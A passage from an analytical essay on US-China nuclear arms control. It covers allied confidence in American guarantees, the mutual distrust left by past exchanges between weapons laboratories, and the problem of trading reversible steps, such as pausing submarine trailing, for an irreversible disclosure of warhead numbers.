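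The second objection is that allies might lose confidence in American protection. Japan, South Korea and Australia rely on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. If Washington publicly accepted that China could destroy American cities, they might doubt that it would risk those cities for them. Cronin and Tsujihiro, in *Trump-Xi Summit’s Nuclear Shadow over Asia*, write that China's build-up is already straining such promises. Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, think the credibility of American commitments will probably erode whatever Washington does, which suggests that staying silent about vulnerability does not protect it very well. The United States also defended Western Europe for decades while the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, though that took large American garrisons and constant consultation,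 and France still built its own bomb.

Americans also doubt that China would reciprocate any restraint, because it gave no substantive response to their proposals in 2023 and then suspended the talks. Chinese experts have a similar complaint. Li recalls that in the early 1990s China showed American scientists around its nuclear weapons laboratory and test site. The United States had indicated that Chinese scientists could visit its Nevada site in return, but then refused. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories collapsed after a congressional report in 1999 accused China of stealing warhead designs. Li adds that the George W. Bush administration had strategic stability removed from the agenda of a long-running unofficial conference. Americans would reply that the espionage charge was serious, but these episodes help explain why Chinese organisers expect to give more than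 they get.

In return for announcing how many warheads it has, China would have reason to ask the United States for a concession that is hard to undo, such as a limit on interceptors. The standard remedy is to exchange small steps that each side can see and reverse. For example, the United States might stop following Chinese submarines from port for a year while China announced its warhead count. But if either government felt cheated, an American submarine could resume its patrol off Hainan within days, while China could not take back the number it had disclosed.
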